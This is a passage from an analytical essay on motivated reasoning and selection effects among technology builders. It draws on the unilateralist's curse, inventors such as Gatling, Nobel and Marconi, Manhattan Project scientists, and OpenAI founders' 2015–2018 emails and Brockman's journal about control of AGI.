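Staff may also trust their company because each sees only a small part of what it does. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought dealing with that harm was someone else's job.

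Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that each team can ignore the details of the other parts. One interviewee compared their work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. Another, who had built machine translation demos, put final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. People closer to the end user saw possible harms more clearly, but they passed responsibility along too. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defense clients described being able to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" because program managers dealt with the customers.

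Widder and Nafus thought at least some of these remarks were sincere statements of fact, not excuses, and some probably were true. One interviewee had no working hours set aside for responsible AI, and another learned only from an announcement that executives had canceled two of the team's large contracts on ethical grounds. People with no time or authority to deal with a problem are not rationalizing when they say it isn't theirs. But the arrangement also suits anyone who would prefer not to know, like the participants in the money-sharing experiment who never clicked to see what the stranger would get. The interviews don't provide enough evidence to distinguish the two cases.

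Contact with the people affected changed how some interviewees acted. One woman's team had a possible client who wanted "object tracking" for a garment factory. She watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized the system would report them for taking breaks. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up.

A frontier developer trains, tests and sells its own models, so it has fewer outsiders to pass responsibility to than most of these interviewees had, but it can still divide the work internally. The teams that train a model, test it and negotiate with governments may each be right that their own work is sound, yet it may be no team's job to judge whether the company as a whole has become too powerful.

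### Overconfident builders without any bias

Power, share ownership and the division of work would all affect the beliefs of people already inside a company. Selection effects can also produce an overconfident group of builders, even if nobody's reasoning is distorted. The clearest case is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom and colleagues compare to an auction in which the highest bidder has probably overpaid.

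Suppose ten groups independently consider a project whose true value to the world is −1, so nobody should do it. Each group's estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so a group is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. A group will think the project is good only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 16%. The chance that all ten groups correctly stay out is 0.841 to the tenth power, or about 18%, so there is an 82% chance that at least one goes ahead.

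The groups that go ahead will on average value the project at about +0.5, which is 1.5 too high. An outsider who questioned them would find that they had weighed the evidence honestly and wanted only to help.

A group that knows about the curse can correct for it by acting only if its estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 1 when there are four groups and projects' true values cluster around zero. If the ten groups in the example used that threshold, the chance that any of them went ahead would fall from 82% to 21%. A good project, with a true value of +1, would still go ahead more than 99% of the time, because at least one of the ten would almost certainly rate it above 1. So the correction does little to block good projects when many groups could carry them out.

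Real AI companies differ from this model. Their founders have often worked together and read the same arguments, so their errors are not independent. If all ten groups shared the same error, the chance of a mistaken launch would be only 16%, but all ten would launch together. The model also assumes that the project is worth the same whoever carries it out, but founders usually say it matters a great deal who builds the technology. This difference doesn't remove the problem, because each founder's estimate of how much safer their own company would be also contains errors.

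The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the view that people should try to lift the curse. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the old pressure to conform, which once offset the curse, may now be weak in science. The case for caution is also stronger when an action can't be undone, as may be true of putting the wrong people in charge of a superintelligence.

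Selection continues after a company is founded. Suppose 70 of a company's 100 employees trust its leaders. If half of the doubters and a tenth of the others leave over a few years, the share who trust the leaders rises from 70% to 81% without anyone changing their mind. To find out whether membership itself changes people's views, researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined and again years later, including those who had left. If power or shared denial increases trust, even people who arrived doubtful should become more trusting, whereas each person's view should stay about the same if selection explains the whole rise.

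Selection also affects who takes part in decisions about the technology. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups facing the unilateralist's curse could decide by majority vote, but they point out a flaw in limiting the vote to those able to carry out the project. Some people chose not to develop that ability because they thought the project was a bad idea, and excluding them biases the vote toward going ahead. Talks on limits for superintelligence would have the same flaw if only the frontier developers took part.

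## What earlier inventors said about the power of their work

Nobody knows yet whether AI developers are right to trust themselves. Earlier inventors also made large claims about what their work would do for the world, and enough time has passed to compare those claims with what happened. The comparison also needs to cover what the inventors stood to gain and what they did once a claim looked wrong.

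### Inventions that would end war

Richard Gatling, who invented an early rapid-fire gun, explained his motives in a letter of June 15, 1877. *The Gatling Gun* (2018) identifies the recipient as Elizabeth Jarvis, a niece of the widow of Samuel Colt, whose factory made the guns. Gatling wrote that in 1861 he had watched troops leave Indianapolis for the Civil War and come back sick, wounded or dead, and that most of the deaths came from illness. He thought a gun that let one man "do as much battle duty as a hundred" would largely remove the need for large armies, so fewer men would face battle and disease.

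Gatling argued in his letter that his gun would make armies smaller, so fewer soldiers would die of disease, though American Heritage groups him with inventors who hoped to make war too terrible to fight. He was right that disease killed more soldiers than fighting did. But a general with better guns can send just as many men as before, and the enemy can buy the same guns. Armies grew, and by 1914, eleven years after Gatling's death, the European powers were sending millions of men against machine guns.

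The letter is weak evidence of why he built the gun, because he wrote it 16 years later, when he had guns to sell. It could be an accurate memory or a rationalization. According to the American Society of Arms Collectors' *The Development of the Gatling Gun* (1991), his friend Benjamin Harrison, later the US president, had encouraged him to turn his talent to weapons, which is consistent with either explanation.

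Ten weeks after the letter, the Gatling Gun Company wrote to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, where a great strike had begun that summer. The blog post *[O]ne Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013) reproduces the company's advice to prepare for the next disturbance, since one gun "can clear a street or track, and keep it clear". Gatling had praised the gun to Jarvis for letting one man do the work of many, and the company was now promoting the same feature to a railroad that might use it on strikers. Gatling may have believed what he wrote to her, but his humane reason evidently did little to limit whom the company would sell to.

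Alfred Nobel, who made a fortune from dynamite and other explosives, believed that sufficiently destructive weapons would deter war, according to the Global Governance Forum's *Bertha von Suttner*. He is often quoted as saying that his factories might end war sooner than peace congresses would, but *Advocate of War or Promoter of Peace?* says only that he "reportedly" told a writer this, so his actions are better evidence. In the 1890s he bought the Swedish company Bofors and developed it as an arms maker. ScandAsia's *How ‘Merchant of Death’ Became a Champion of Peace* reports that he also asked Suttner, a leader of the peace movement, to inform and convince him, and promised to do something great for the movement. His will set up a peace prize, partly for people who promoted peace congresses.

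Suttner later said Nobel's will showed that he had gradually come to see the peace movement's goals as attainable. She had led the movement and won the prize, so she had a stake in that reading too. Someone protecting a comfortable belief would have had little reason to fund an approach he had doubted, as Nobel did, but he made the gift in his will, so it cost his factories nothing while he ran them.

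Guglielmo Marconi made the boldest claim, predicting in October 1912 that wireless "will make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". The quotation comes from an interview, Narodny's *Marconi's Plans for the World* (1912), and may not be his exact words. He did not explain how wireless would do this, and in the same interview he said its uses would "possibly" include military ones.

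Marconi had a large commercial stake in wireless. He said an Atlantic cable cost $4 million, while he could equip a pair of wireless stations for under $150,000, and he expected the competing wireless companies to merge into one international union. But he also predicted that governments would own the main sources of wireless power and that the great corporations would disappear, a forecast that is hard to explain by self-interest.

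The First World War began less than two years later. In *Marconi on the War Needs and Ideals of Italy* (1917), Marconi, by then an Italian senator, explained why Italy had given up its neutrality and how the United States could help. After the war, in *Device to Supplant News Tickers* (1920), he wrote that new wireless inventions had been commandeered since 1914, and he promised marvels beyond human imagination. He was not noticeably more cautious about the future, even though the war had shown how useful wireless was to armies.

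### The atomic bomb after the German threat had gone

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb (and the model for Altman's proposed AI project), began with the argument that if they did not build the bomb, Nazi Germany might build it first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project with the British team, had a narrower version. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him recalling that he "convinced" himself the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation, so that Germany would never use one. In 1985 Rotblat called this argument a rationalization and thought it had flaws. He had worked it out before joining, though, so if it was biased, it was closer to motivated reasoning than to rationalizing afterwards.

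The Allied scientists' fear of a German atomic bomb turned out to be mistaken. *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, a first-person account in Times Higher Education, explains that the German project had practically folded by 1942, before the American one started in earnest. The Allied scientists did not know this, and because their own calculations had shown that a bomb was feasible, they assumed that German physicists had reached the same result. They greatly overestimated Germany's chance of success, but this was probably an honest error, since a well-informed person with no wish to build a bomb could have made the same estimate.

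The scientists' conduct as the threat faded is more revealing. At a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. *Rotblat Account* describes Rotblat's shock, because Soviet soldiers were dying by the thousand every day in the war against Germany. Yet even Rotblat, who eventually left, stayed for another nine months, though his reason for being there had weakened. In *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls already suspecting that his presence was unjustified, since a bomb that took the Americans so long would take the Germans longer, but he could not rule out that they had found a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

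According to the documentary *Day After Trinity*, American intelligence learned in late 1944 that the German effort to build an atomic bomb had failed, and shortly afterwards the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, began working six-day weeks. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist and the brother of the laboratory's director, recalled that "nobody slowed up one little bit" when Germany surrendered in May 1945. He said that they kept working because the machinery had caught them in its trap and they wanted to get the thing to go, not because of the war with Japan.

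Rotblat had asked colleagues why they stayed. The reason they gave most often was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the theory was right and thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others accepted that a bomb might save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

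Rotblat, who left on principle, admitted that he could not guarantee he would behave any better if a similar situation arose, which makes his account of those who stayed easier to trust. The argument about Japan was also serious, and it did not depend on Germany. It had become the main justification for a project that most of the scientists had joined for another reason.

Richard Feynman, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, said in a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos From Below*, that people start for a good reason, then work hard and enjoy it, and "you stop thinking, you know; you just stop". In a 1981 BBC interview, published as *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, he blamed himself for forgetting why he was doing the work. It never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. On this account, Feynman never asked whether he should continue, so he had no chance to weigh the evidence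 badly. His stake was his enjoyment of the work, which would not have shown up in a review of his financial interests.

Secrecy made the question harder to raise. Robert Wilson, another Los Alamos physicist, said in *Day After Trinity* that leaving after the German defeat "simply was not in the air" and that he knew of nobody who had left or suggested it. Rotblat had left more than four months before the surrender, but the laboratory's intelligence chief had insisted that he tell nobody the real reason. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In Bénabou's model, people are more willing to face bad news when their colleagues do, but the one colleague who had acted on the news could not tell the others why he left.

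Wilson organized a meeting on what the bomb would mean for civilization. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, tried to talk him out of it but came anyway, along with 30 to 50 others. They discussed whether to continue building the bomb. Oppenheimer argued that the world should know about it while governments were setting up the United Nations, or they would design the organization in ignorance. Wilson recalled that everyone agreed and decided to go back to the laboratory and work as hard as they could.

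The argument was respectable, and it supported exactly what they were already doing. It also had a deadline, but the work continued after delegates signed the United Nations charter on June 26, 1945, almost three weeks before the first bomb test. The argument still had some force then, because the organization did not formally exist until October.

Most of these recollections date from at least thirty years later, after Hiroshima and the arms race. People who regret something may exaggerate how thoughtless they were, and documentary makers tend to choose the most striking interviews, so documents from 1945 are a useful check on them.

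### Scientists who objected in 1945

In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) on the bomb's political consequences. They stated that fear of a German bomb had been the "compelling reason" for building one so fast, which supports the later memories of how the work began. But they also wrote that they had constantly feared German progress until the last day of the European war. For them the reason had lapsed only a month earlier, not in late 1944, so the date at which a given scientist should have reconsidered depends on what that scientist had heard.

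The committee opposed a surprise attack on Japan. It argued that a country that secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would have trouble persuading others to ban it, and it proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations on a desert or barren island. It expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

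They also anticipated the objection that Congress and the public would demand a return on the money already spent. They answered that Americans would understand preparing a weapon only for an extreme emergency, and that the installations could serve peaceful purposes such as power production. That answer suited nuclear scientists, whose field would keep its plants and its importance. They did not ask for bomb production to stop. If no treaty was possible, they wanted the government to delay revealing the weapon while it built up a larger lead.

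The physicist Leo Szilard, a member of the committee, then wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). It was dated July 17, the day after the first test, and had 70 signatures, including his own. The signers said that the danger of a German atomic attack was "averted" and that they therefore felt they had to speak. They asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. In a letter to colleagues earlier that month, Szilard had argued that they would have far less excuse for silence than the Germans who had not protested against the Nazis.

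Neither the president nor the secretary of war saw Szilard's petition before Hiroshima. Two lists in the same government file as the petition sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates their jobs had ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, later said he had avoided the dispute because he felt politically ignorant as an immigrant, had not thought the matter through, and wanted to stay on good terms with Oppenheimer.

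The end of the German threat did change some people's conduct. But these scientists contested how the government would use the bomb after they had helped make it, when they had little power left over it. Rotblat left the project earlier, but his departure had little effect on it.

### "Technically sweet"

In well-known testimony at his 1954 security clearance hearing, Robert Oppenheimer said that people who see a "technically sweet" idea pursue it first and leave the debate over its use until they have made it work. He said it had been that way with the atomic bomb, and that he did not think anybody had opposed making it. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints the testimony.

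Oppenheimer was mainly talking about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than the atomic bomb. In 1949 he chaired a government advisory committee that recommended against developing it, partly on ethical grounds. By early 1951 physicists had found a much better design. Oppenheimer testified that he could hardly imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known about that design in 1949. He also testified that its later reports never mentioned the moral issues.

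The physicists may have dropped an ethical objection partly because the engineering became more attractive. But the design also made the hope of preventing a race less realistic, because if American physicists could find a workable approach, Soviet physicists probably could too. Oppenheimer gave this reason himself. He still thought everyone would have been safer if neither side had built the weapon, but he had come to believe that the United States probably could not have stopped the Soviets from getting it.

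Oppenheimer said the line while defending his own loyalty, though people often quote it as a confession about science in general. The government was accusing him of having obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so it helped him to suggest that better physics would have ended his opposition.

In the same testimony Oppenheimer said he firmly believed that such weapons were "going to put an end to major total wars", though perhaps not in his lifetime. Nobel had similar hopes for explosives. Since 1945 no two nuclear powers have fought a total war with each other. Deterrence may be the reason, and if so, Oppenheimer's optimism was justified. But a few decades without such a war could also owe a good deal to luck, and a single failure of deterrence would be catastrophic.

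### Google's advertising and Facebook's growth

Internet founders had smaller stakes than the bomb makers, and some stated their beliefs unusually clearly before they made money. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, described their prototype search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone use distracts drivers, and they pointed out that a search engine selling phone advertisements would have trouble defending that result to its advertisers. They added that such bias would be hard to detect because even experts struggle to evaluate search engines. They concluded that the world needed a competitive, transparent search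 engine in the academic realm.

Google began selling search advertisements in 2000, and advertising became its main source of income. The obvious explanation is that Brin and Page changed their minds because advertising was profitable. But their 1998 argument may also have been self-serving, since it favored academic search engines and they were academics who had built one.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin also had an answer to their 1998 warning that advertising would bias search engines. When Google went public in 2004, they told investors that the company labeled its advertisements and did not accept payment for its search results, and they compared this to a well-run newspaper. Separating advertisements from search results is a real safeguard against results that serve advertisers, and someone who took the warning seriously might well have invented it. It does less to help outsiders detect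 bias, which they still cannot easily do because Google keeps much of its ranking method secret, partly for the good reason that spammers would exploit it.

Some bias did appear, though in a form Brin and Page had not stressed. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own shopping-comparison service better placement than rivals' services, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. This bias favored Google more than its advertisers, and the labels on the advertisements would not have prevented it.

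Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, was much blunter in an internal memo of June 2016. He wrote that connecting people might lead to someone's death, either by exposing them to bullies or through a terrorist attack planned with Facebook's tools. He still argued that anything that connected more people more often was "de facto" good, and that this justified the company's questionable ways of gaining users, such as how it imported their contacts.

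Bosworth's argument differs from Gatling's and Marconi's optimism because he openly listed the harms. He did not need to underestimate them, since his premise made growth good however much harm it did.

BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018. Bosworth replied that he did not agree with it and had not agreed with it even when he wrote it. He said he had meant to provoke a discussion. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that he and most people at the company had strongly disagreed with the memo, and that Facebook had never believed that the ends justify the means. He added that the company had changed its mission the year before because connecting people was not enough by itself.

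The replies may be true. Managers do write provocative things to start arguments, and a memo that shocked colleagues is poor evidence of what they all believed. But both men replied after the memo was published, when agreeing with it would have been very damaging. Bosworth later became the company's chief technology officer, which could mean that Zuckerberg valued a provocateur or that he did not much mind the memo. Better evidence would be records of whether Facebook gave up growth practices the memo defended after staff found them harmful, and how much growth it was willing to lose.

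### What a few striking cases can show

These cases are not a fair sample of inventors, because people repeat striking failures, such as Marconi's promise of peace two years before a world war, more often than accurate forecasts. A handful of famous examples also can't show how often a financial stake leads inventors astray. In the same interview, Marconi correctly predicted widespread wireless telephony and much cheaper long-distance messages, though he had just as much money at stake in those forecasts. He may have been more accurate about them because he could test equipment and add up costs, whereas he had no way to test a theory of war.

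A failed prediction is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning, since honest people also make bad forecasts. Work that continues after its stated reason has gone is stronger evidence, because something else must be keeping it going. The original reason can still have been sincere. Rotblat and Feynman both seem to have joined out of real fear of Germany, but only Rotblat left when that fear ended.

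When a project continues after its stated reason disappears, how much an outsider should conclude about whether it depended on that reason depends on how easily people could have stopped. Suppose the outsider starts out thinking it equally likely that the reason sustains the project and that it is only a justification. If projects that depend on their reason stop 90% of the time when it disappears, and the others never stop, the chance that this one depended on its reason falls from 50% to about 9%. If momentum, secrecy and a continuing war mean that even sincere projects stop only 30% of the time, it falls only to about 41%. Los Alamos in 1945 was closer to the second situation. An individual scientist who could resign was somewhat closer to the first, although Rotblat's thick and largely invented security file shows that resigning was not simple either.

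AI companies would face a comparable moment if an effective agreement held back the careless rivals they cite as a reason to keep building. They might then find new reasons to continue, as the scientists at Wilson's meeting did. Those reasons would be more convincing if the companies had given them before the agreement and had said then how much risk they could justify without the argument about rivals.

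## What OpenAI's founders wrote about control, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI's founders wrote down many of their reasons before they knew how the company would turn out. One of them later sued two of the others, so anyone can now read emails, texts and parts of a private journal from the years when they argued about who should control AGI.

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity he had funded into a business. Some emails became public through court filings, and OpenAI published others in blog posts in March and December 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on a web forum, puts them in order and marks the ones that came from OpenAI's posts. In the December post, OpenAI (2024) used the emails to argue that Musk had wanted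 a for-profit company too.

Brockman's journal became public in January 2026, after Musk's lawyers obtained it in discovery. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted several entries and sent the case to trial. A day later, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) put longer passages from the journal beside the excerpts in Musk's filing.

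### Spreading power, and sharing research for a while

In June 2015, a month after suggesting a "Manhattan Project for AI", Altman wrote to Musk that the lab should create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. He also proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, govern the lab and decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what was good for the world. Musk replied that he agreed on everything.

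In December 2015, Musk and Altman traded drafts of the public announcement. Musk's draft said that the power of AI should not be "overly concentrated", and Altman's said that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Musk also told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, so its wording is weak evidence of what either man believed. In April 2016, Musk told an aide that the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that they had created OpenAI for that reason. But he was answering a journalist's question and may have expected to see his answer in print.

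Altman's plan for a small governing group does not contradict the 2015 aim, since somebody has to run a laboratory. But it let five people, including the two men agreeing to it, settle the hardest questions about a technology meant for everyone. Some unease about Musk's influence also predates the launch. A catalog of trial exhibits on Hugging Face includes texts from November 2015 in which Ilya Sutskever, about to become a co-founder, worried about Musk "bankrolling it".

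On January 2, 2016, Musk forwarded his co-founders an email that questioned whether giving away AI research would make anyone safer. The exhibit catalog identifies the sender as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind. Hassabis linked to an essay arguing that AI might improve very suddenly and that safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI, in which case publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

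Sutskever replied within an hour that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

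Critics can read this as deception, with the founders using openness to hire idealistic researchers while planning to end it. But Sutskever was also conceding a serious safety argument to a critic, and the founders did not hide the concession. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a WIRED fact checker, in which he wrote that giving away research was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He left out the part about recruitment. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing.

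Musk's "Yup" also weakens his grounds for objecting that OpenAI shares less. When Microsoft gained an exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020, he wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open". He had accepted that OpenAI would share less, but Sutskever had justified that on safety grounds, and the license was a commercial deal. Hassabis also had an interest in how open OpenAI was, because his lab competed with it for researchers who were attracted by openness.

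### The for-profit company and Musk's terms

By mid-2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computers they needed. On July 12, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI might ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. With the money, he wrote, they would have a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The industry's later spending confirmed that the need for money was real. That need also led them toward a for-profit company, which suited everyone in the conversation because it could give them shares.

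The next day Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI, about a meeting with Musk. Musk had said that a nonprofit was right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman sketched a path from a research nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018 and then to a "government project", for which he wrote question marks instead of a date.

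Zilis relayed Brockman and Sutskever's concerns to Musk in notes on August 28. They could accept Musk having near-full control for the first two or three years if he put in enough time, but they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and asked Zilis to encourage them to go and start a company.

Talks resumed anyway, and on September 4 Brockman and Zilis exchanged messages that described Musk as close to immovable on owning 50% to 60% of the shares. On September 13, Musk proposed a board structure and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Investors in the first round, mostly Musk, would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12 members, or to 16 if it really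 ended up "deciding the fate of the world". With 16 members, Musk's four seats would give him 25% of the votes.

A rule in the same email could have kept Musk's control from changing quickly. New directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could keep a newcomer out. If Musk's four appointees voted together, they could have kept the board at seven and preserved their majority indefinitely. That supports the fear of permanent control, but Musk may not have intended it. He wrote that he was very tired and that the plan was only approximately right. He also wrote that if everyone else they invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose", which someone set on absolute control would be unlikely to write.

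Notes from a call that month show Musk wondering how to turn the nonprofit into an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that was also a B-corp (the founders' name for a public benefit corporation) or an ordinary company. He said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". He might have meant that the new company had to deserve its reputation, or only that it had to keep it. Musk quoted the words about philanthropy in a court filing as evidence that he had insisted on a charitable purpose, and the judge's ruling repeated them. OpenAI quoted the full sentence, which shows that he was planning a move away from a pure nonprofit. He registered a public benefit corporation for this on September 15.

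Brockman used the same phrase in a January 2018 email to Musk, calling the moral high ground "our biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, give governments unbiased advice, and "be perceived as" a place that provides a public good. Both men valued a good reputation partly for what it could get them. That fits the reputational version of moral licensing, though neither suggested that it would excuse bad conduct. Brockman also wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and listed safety work that he wanted to be more than a "fig leaf".

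In the same email, Brockman claimed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad outline, within three years. That forecast was wrong, and it made the company look good. But the founders were also too optimistic about research that had little to do with their virtue. In July 2017, Sutskever expected robotics to be completely solved within three years, and he expected OpenAI to solve adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, by the end of August. So Brockman may have made his claim more because he generally overestimated how fast research moves than because he especially wanted to see OpenAI as the safest lab.

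### "Honest Thoughts"

On September 20, 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman signed. They wrote that they had been about to make a final commitment the day before when they realized they had been wrong to keep several concerns to themselves. They had done so because they were afraid of harming the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners.

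Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They didn't accuse him of lying when he said he didn't want that control, but they worried that he would choose to keep it as AGI came closer, "despite current intent to the contrary". They pointed out that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual in it once it was on track to AGI.

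They also shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. For the same reason, they told Musk, it was a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when some other structure could avoid the danger. They did not say what that other structure would be.

Musk's two critics may have meant what they wrote. They risked losing the backing of a very rich partner by holding him to the standard that all of them applied to a rival, and they offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. They may also have been bargaining, since less control for Musk probably meant more for them, and they would lose nothing by their offer unless someone accepted it. Either way, their argument about control is sound, because the rule about new directors would have let Musk keep his majority.

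The part addressed to Altman was shorter. Sutskever and Brockman praised the depth of his thinking and told Musk that Altman had been a counterbalance to him. But they wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgment because they did not understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for what someone is trying to minimize. They could not see why he cared so much about being chief executive, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it related to his political goals.

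Changing reasons can be a sign of rationalization, because someone who has already settled on a conclusion can replace one justification with another. They can also mean that the person is answering different objections on different days or still working out what they want. The passage has attracted more suspicion since OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, but in hindsight it is easy to read a warning into questions that colleagues might ask any ambitious partner. Two days after the email, Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in the pair and had found their messages inconsistent and at times "childish". One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* thought this was a way of dismissing legitimate concerns. But the words come from Zilis's summary, and Altman may have been complaining mostly about the inconsistency, since the pair had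 nearly accepted the deal the day before.

Sutskever and Brockman then criticized themselves for letting the idea of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions. They said this was why they had not pressed the issue of control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. Earlier in the email, they admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean because it "seemed so hubristic".

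Few documents come closer to a first-hand account of motivated reasoning by an AI developer. Sutskever and Brockman mainly describe failing to pursue a question, much like the participants who never clicked to see what the stranger would get. The notes of August 28 complicate the confession, because the two had raised the question of absolute control three weeks earlier and let it go after Musk threatened to end the talks. Equity may explain why they let it go, but so may fear of losing Musk, which the email also gives as a reason. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, and Sutskever and Brockman could have overestimated or underestimated the influence of equity. They also had a tactical reason to confess something, because it softened their criticism of the other two.

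The confession still deserves some weight, because it was embarrassing and because money and principle conflicted here. If the equity was good enough, raising the question of control put it at risk. Nine minutes after the email, Musk replied that he had had enough. He told them to do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". He may have been punishing them for refusing him control, but his suspicion had some basis, since they had just told him that money had been driving their decisions.

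Altman wrote the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever said through Zilis that they would like to continue with it too.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman has kept a journal since 2010 to work through decisions. Cohen, in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*, reports that Musk's lawyers had hundreds of pages of it and that Brockman testified he wrote it for himself. He had less reason to try to look good in it than in an email to a funder.

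Brockman's most quoted entry dates from the negotiations with Musk. Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

Musk's lawyer presented the question as proof that Brockman was after riches. He got Brockman to confirm that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion, that he had paid nothing for it, and that he had not given back the extra $29 billion. According to Local News Matters, Brockman answered that he had meant a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. He thereby accepted that he wanted the money, so the entry is good evidence that he had a personal financial goal while he was deciding who should control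 OpenAI. But it does not show that the goal changed his view of Musk, because he also objected to losing his say, as someone with no interest in money might have done.

The entry is also hard to reconcile with "Honest Thoughts". If Musk's terms ruined the economics, good enough equity can hardly be the reason Brockman kept quiet about control. The terms may have changed between the two documents. The judge's ruling dates the entry to September 2017, while Local News Matters dates it to August.

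On November 6, 2017, after breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The judge wrote that his notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive Musk.

*Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) places this line after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which makes it look like a confession. The longer text that OpenAI published suggests that the line came before the meeting. Brockman next drafted what they should say, starting with "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape", and only later described how the meeting had gone. He seems to have been looking for something true to tell Musk. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a formal commitment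 that included two more board seats and a promise not to quit for some time, and Brockman and Sutskever never gave it.

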